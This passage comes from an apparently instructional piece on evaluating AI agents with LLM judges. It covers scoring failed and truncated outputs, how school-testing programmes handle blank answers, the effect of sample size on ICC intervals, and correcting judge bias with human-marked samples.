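To measure performance, the company should use the 3.6 in the last row. Its policy is to count every failed report as 0, including the three truncated reports that Judge B scored 2. Leaving failures out of this average also would raise it to 6.0 and reward the agent for crashing on difficult tasks. Suppose a rival agent finishes 95 of the 100 tasks and its completed reports average 5. Its average over all tasks is 4.75, which is higher than 3.6. If the company compared only completed reports, it would choose the first agent because 6.0 is higher than 5, even though that agent fails on 40 of the 100 tasks.

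### How school tests treat blank answers

Large testing programmes that use human markers also have to decide what to do with blank answers. TIMSS, an international study of pupils' mathematics and science, measures reliability by having two people independently score a random sample of 200 responses to each question that needs a human marker. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) reports that the online scoring system for 2023 removed blank responses before markers saw them, including those in the reliability sample. The agreement figure therefore covers only non-blank responses.

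Bookbinder and colleagues describe how TIMSS also uses separate codes for questions that a pupil never received, skipped, or answered and then erased. Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* that the percentage of pupils who answered a question correctly leaves out those who skipped it or did not reach it. A separate set of percentages covers every pupil who received the question, and shows how many skipped it or ran out of time. An evaluator of AI agents can similarly publish the quality of completed outputs next to a breakdown of all the tasks.

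The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the main national school test in the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, has instead included blank and off-task answers in its agreement figures. Its *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, which covers the 2023 reading test for 13-year-olds, states that the figures include the special codes for omitted, off-task and illegible answers. NCES's *Score range and percent agreement for the constructed-response items used in scaling* states the same rule for blank, off-task and unscorable answers in the 2012 reading test for 17-year-olds.

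There is a reasonable case for including some of these, such as off-task answers, because markers have to read them to classify them and may disagree. Blank pages don't require that judgment, but including them usually raises exact agreement only modestly. If two markers agree on 60 percent of the non-blank essays and a tenth of all papers are blank, including the blanks raises overall agreement to 64 percent. An ICC that treated the blanks as zeros could rise far more.

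Tyack and colleagues describe a warning flag for any question on which the two markers agree less than 85 percent of the time. According to NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*, agreement should approach 100 percent on a simple two-point mathematics question, but 60 percent is acceptable for a complex piece of writing on a six-point scale. Evaluators who use one threshold for everything would therefore penalise judges for using a finer scale.

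### Borderline outputs

Critics could object that any line between failed and completed outputs is partly arbitrary. This objection is serious because a few borderline cases can change the result substantially. In the market-report example, the eight truncated reports could have gone into either group.

| Outputs counted as completed | ICC |
|---|---|
| The 60 finished reports | 0.34 |
| Those 60 and the three truncated reports that Judge B gave 2 | 0.51 |
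| Those 60 and all eight truncated reports | 0.70 |

An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing these figures could report almost any value between 0.34 and 0.70. Writing the rule down in advance prevents this, and publishing the results under the alternative rules shows readers how much the figure depends on the rule. The judges' marks for the 60 finished reports are the same in every row, so the larger figures are still poor guides to how the judges grade finished work.

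A complete but terrible report that every judge scores 0 would have the same effect, so the results should also include the number of unanimous zeros among the completed outputs.

Truncated outputs do not always receive low marks. In the dental study, 35 of the 400 responses from two versions of the coach hit the length limit. Nearly all 35 contained feedback followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text. The researchers compared the judges' average scores for these responses with those for the other 365.

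| Judge | Relevance, truncated | Relevance, others | Completeness, truncated | Completeness, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

None of these averages is near 0, and the judges disagreed about how much the stray text mattered. Four cut their relevance scores sharply, while Granite's barely changed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* calls GPT-6.1 Sol's higher completeness score for truncated responses a failure, since the scores should have gone down. That seems too harsh, because completeness measured whether the response covered the important clinical points, and a response can cover them before it starts repeating itself. The difference was also only 0.026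 on 35 responses.

Whether such outputs count as failed depends on what the coach is for. A dental student might find the feedback useful and ignore the rest, but a company that shows the text to paying customers might call it unusable. The researchers therefore planned to compare the two coaches with and without the truncated responses. One coach was ahead in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, but they treat this as only a weak preference, partly because the other coach produced all the truncated responses.

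### When a refusal is the right answer

A refusal is a failed output only if the agent should have done the task. Many safety tests include requests that the agent should decline, and a clear refusal of such a request is a completed output. Judges may have plenty to assess in it, such as whether it gives a reason or offers a safe alternative.

Before the agent runs, the evaluator can record whether it should complete or refuse each task. If the agent refuses a task it should have completed, the output goes into the failed group, but the judges score a correct refusal under separate criteria. If the agent carries out a request it should have refused, the output is bad but still counts as completed. If the four refused market reports had all involved requests for stolen company data, the failure rate would have been 36 percent instead of 40.

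Some refusals will be debatable. The evaluator can have people label these tasks without seeing the agent's output, and report the results both ways if the labelers disagree.

### Narrow ranges and small samples

Removing the failures lowers the coefficient, but a coefficient of 0.34 could reflect range restriction rather than poor judging. The average gap between the judges' scores helps distinguish the two explanations, because it is measured in points and does not depend directly on how much the reports differ. Here the gap is 1.4 points, so the judges disagree substantially. A gap of 0.2 points with the same coefficient would more likely mean that the reports were too alike to rank.

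Evaluators can fix a narrow range by adding completed outputs of varied quality, for example from a quality ladder or from other agents that attempted the same tasks.

Excluding failures also leaves fewer outputs, which makes the ICC estimate less certain. The table shows the 95 percent interval, calculated with a standard formula, for different numbers of completed reports if the estimate stays at 0.34.

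| Completed reports | 95 percent interval for an ICC of 0.34 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.17 to 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| 240 | 0.22 to 0.45 |

With 15 completed reports, the evaluator knows almost nothing about the judges' reliability and should say so. The same formula gives the pooled coefficient of 0.88 a much narrower interval, from 0.82 to 0.92. That precision is partly false because the formula assumes roughly normal scores, and the zeros from failed outputs violate that assumption.

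Evaluators can get enough completed outputs by running more tasks. An agent that fails 40 percent of the time needs about 400 tasks to produce 240 completed reports. Judges can also score completed outputs from an agent that fails less often, as long as those outputs resemble the ones the evaluator cares about.

### Close agreement does not make raw scores safe

Even if the two judges had agreed closely on the 60 finished reports, the company could not have substituted their marks for human ones. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated experiments comparing groups of outputs of equal quality, so any significant difference was a false alarm. The statistical tests should have produced false alarms about 5 percent of the time, but with biased judges they often produced far more.

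Closer agreement between the judge and human raters did not reliably reduce the risk of false alarms. For scores on a short numeric scale, the false-alarm rate was highest when agreement, measured by weighted kappa or the ICC, was about 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, a higher kappa did lower the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still cause false alarms about 37 percent of the time.

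This is probably because agreement depends heavily on random noise, while false alarms come from bias that favours one group. When a judge makes few random errors, even a small bias stands out in a large sample. The simulations support this explanation, because the false-alarm rate stayed near 5 percent at every level of agreement when the judge was unbiased.

Arawjo also gives an example that uses 860 real essays on four topics, written by students in the United States who were learning English. Trained raters had given essays on the four topics almost equal scores, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). Six LLM judges then scored the essays, and their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human marks on a sample of 120, a level researchers often call "substantial agreement". But the judges' raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), mainly because the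 judges overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

The solution that Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small random sample of human marks to correct a much larger set of judge scores. In its simplest form, for an average:

corrected average = judges' average over all outputs + average of (human mark − judges' mark) over the sample

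Suppose people mark 30 of the completed market reports and give them 0.8 points less than the judges on average. The corrected average for completed reports is then 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.2, and the agent's score over all 100 tasks falls from 3.6 to about 3.1. The method widens the interval around the result, because 30 human marks give only a rough estimate of the judges' bias. On the essays, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays people marked, it found a significant difference in 5 percent of cases.

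Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies these corrections. It needs at least 15 human marks for each group of outputs, and Arawjo advises collecting 30 or more. Separating the failures first makes better use of those marks. A random sample of 30 from all 100 market-report tasks would include about 12 failures, which people and judges would nearly all score 0. Those 12 would raise the agreement figure but give almost no information about the judges' errors on finished reports. The company's rule already fixes the score of every failure, so people can mark 30 completed reports instead.

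If every output in the human-marked sample were an empty file, people and judges would agree perfectly, and the software would find no error to correct. Arawjo warns that perfect agreement on 30 items "raises more questions than it answers" and notes that evalstats currently treats such a judge as perfect. As a stopgap, evaluators can add two invented items to each group, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low, and disclose this. The added items keep some uncertainty in the calculation, but they do not make up for a sample that contains only easy cases.

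### A model paragraph

An evaluator could report the market-report results as follows.

> The agent failed 40 of 100 tasks (95 percent interval: 31 to 50 percent). Before scoring, software classed 17 outputs as empty, 11 as crashed and 8 as truncated, and a person classed 4 as refusals of legitimate tasks. The agent averaged 3.6 out of 10 with failures counted as 0, and 6.0 on the 60 completed reports alone. Two LLM judges scored every output once, and the software could read all 200 replies. On the completed reports, their scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, matched exactly in 45 percent of cases and differed by 1.4 points on average. The ICC for a single judge was 0.34 (95 percent interval: 0.10 to 0.55), which is too low for ranking individual reports. Both judges gave 0 to 37 of the 40 failures and to none of the completed reports. Including all the failures raises the ICC to 0.88,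 mainly because failed and completed reports score so differently. Including only the 8 truncated reports with the completed ones raises it from 0.34 to 0.70. People have not yet scored any of the reports, so we do not know whether the judges' scores are correct.
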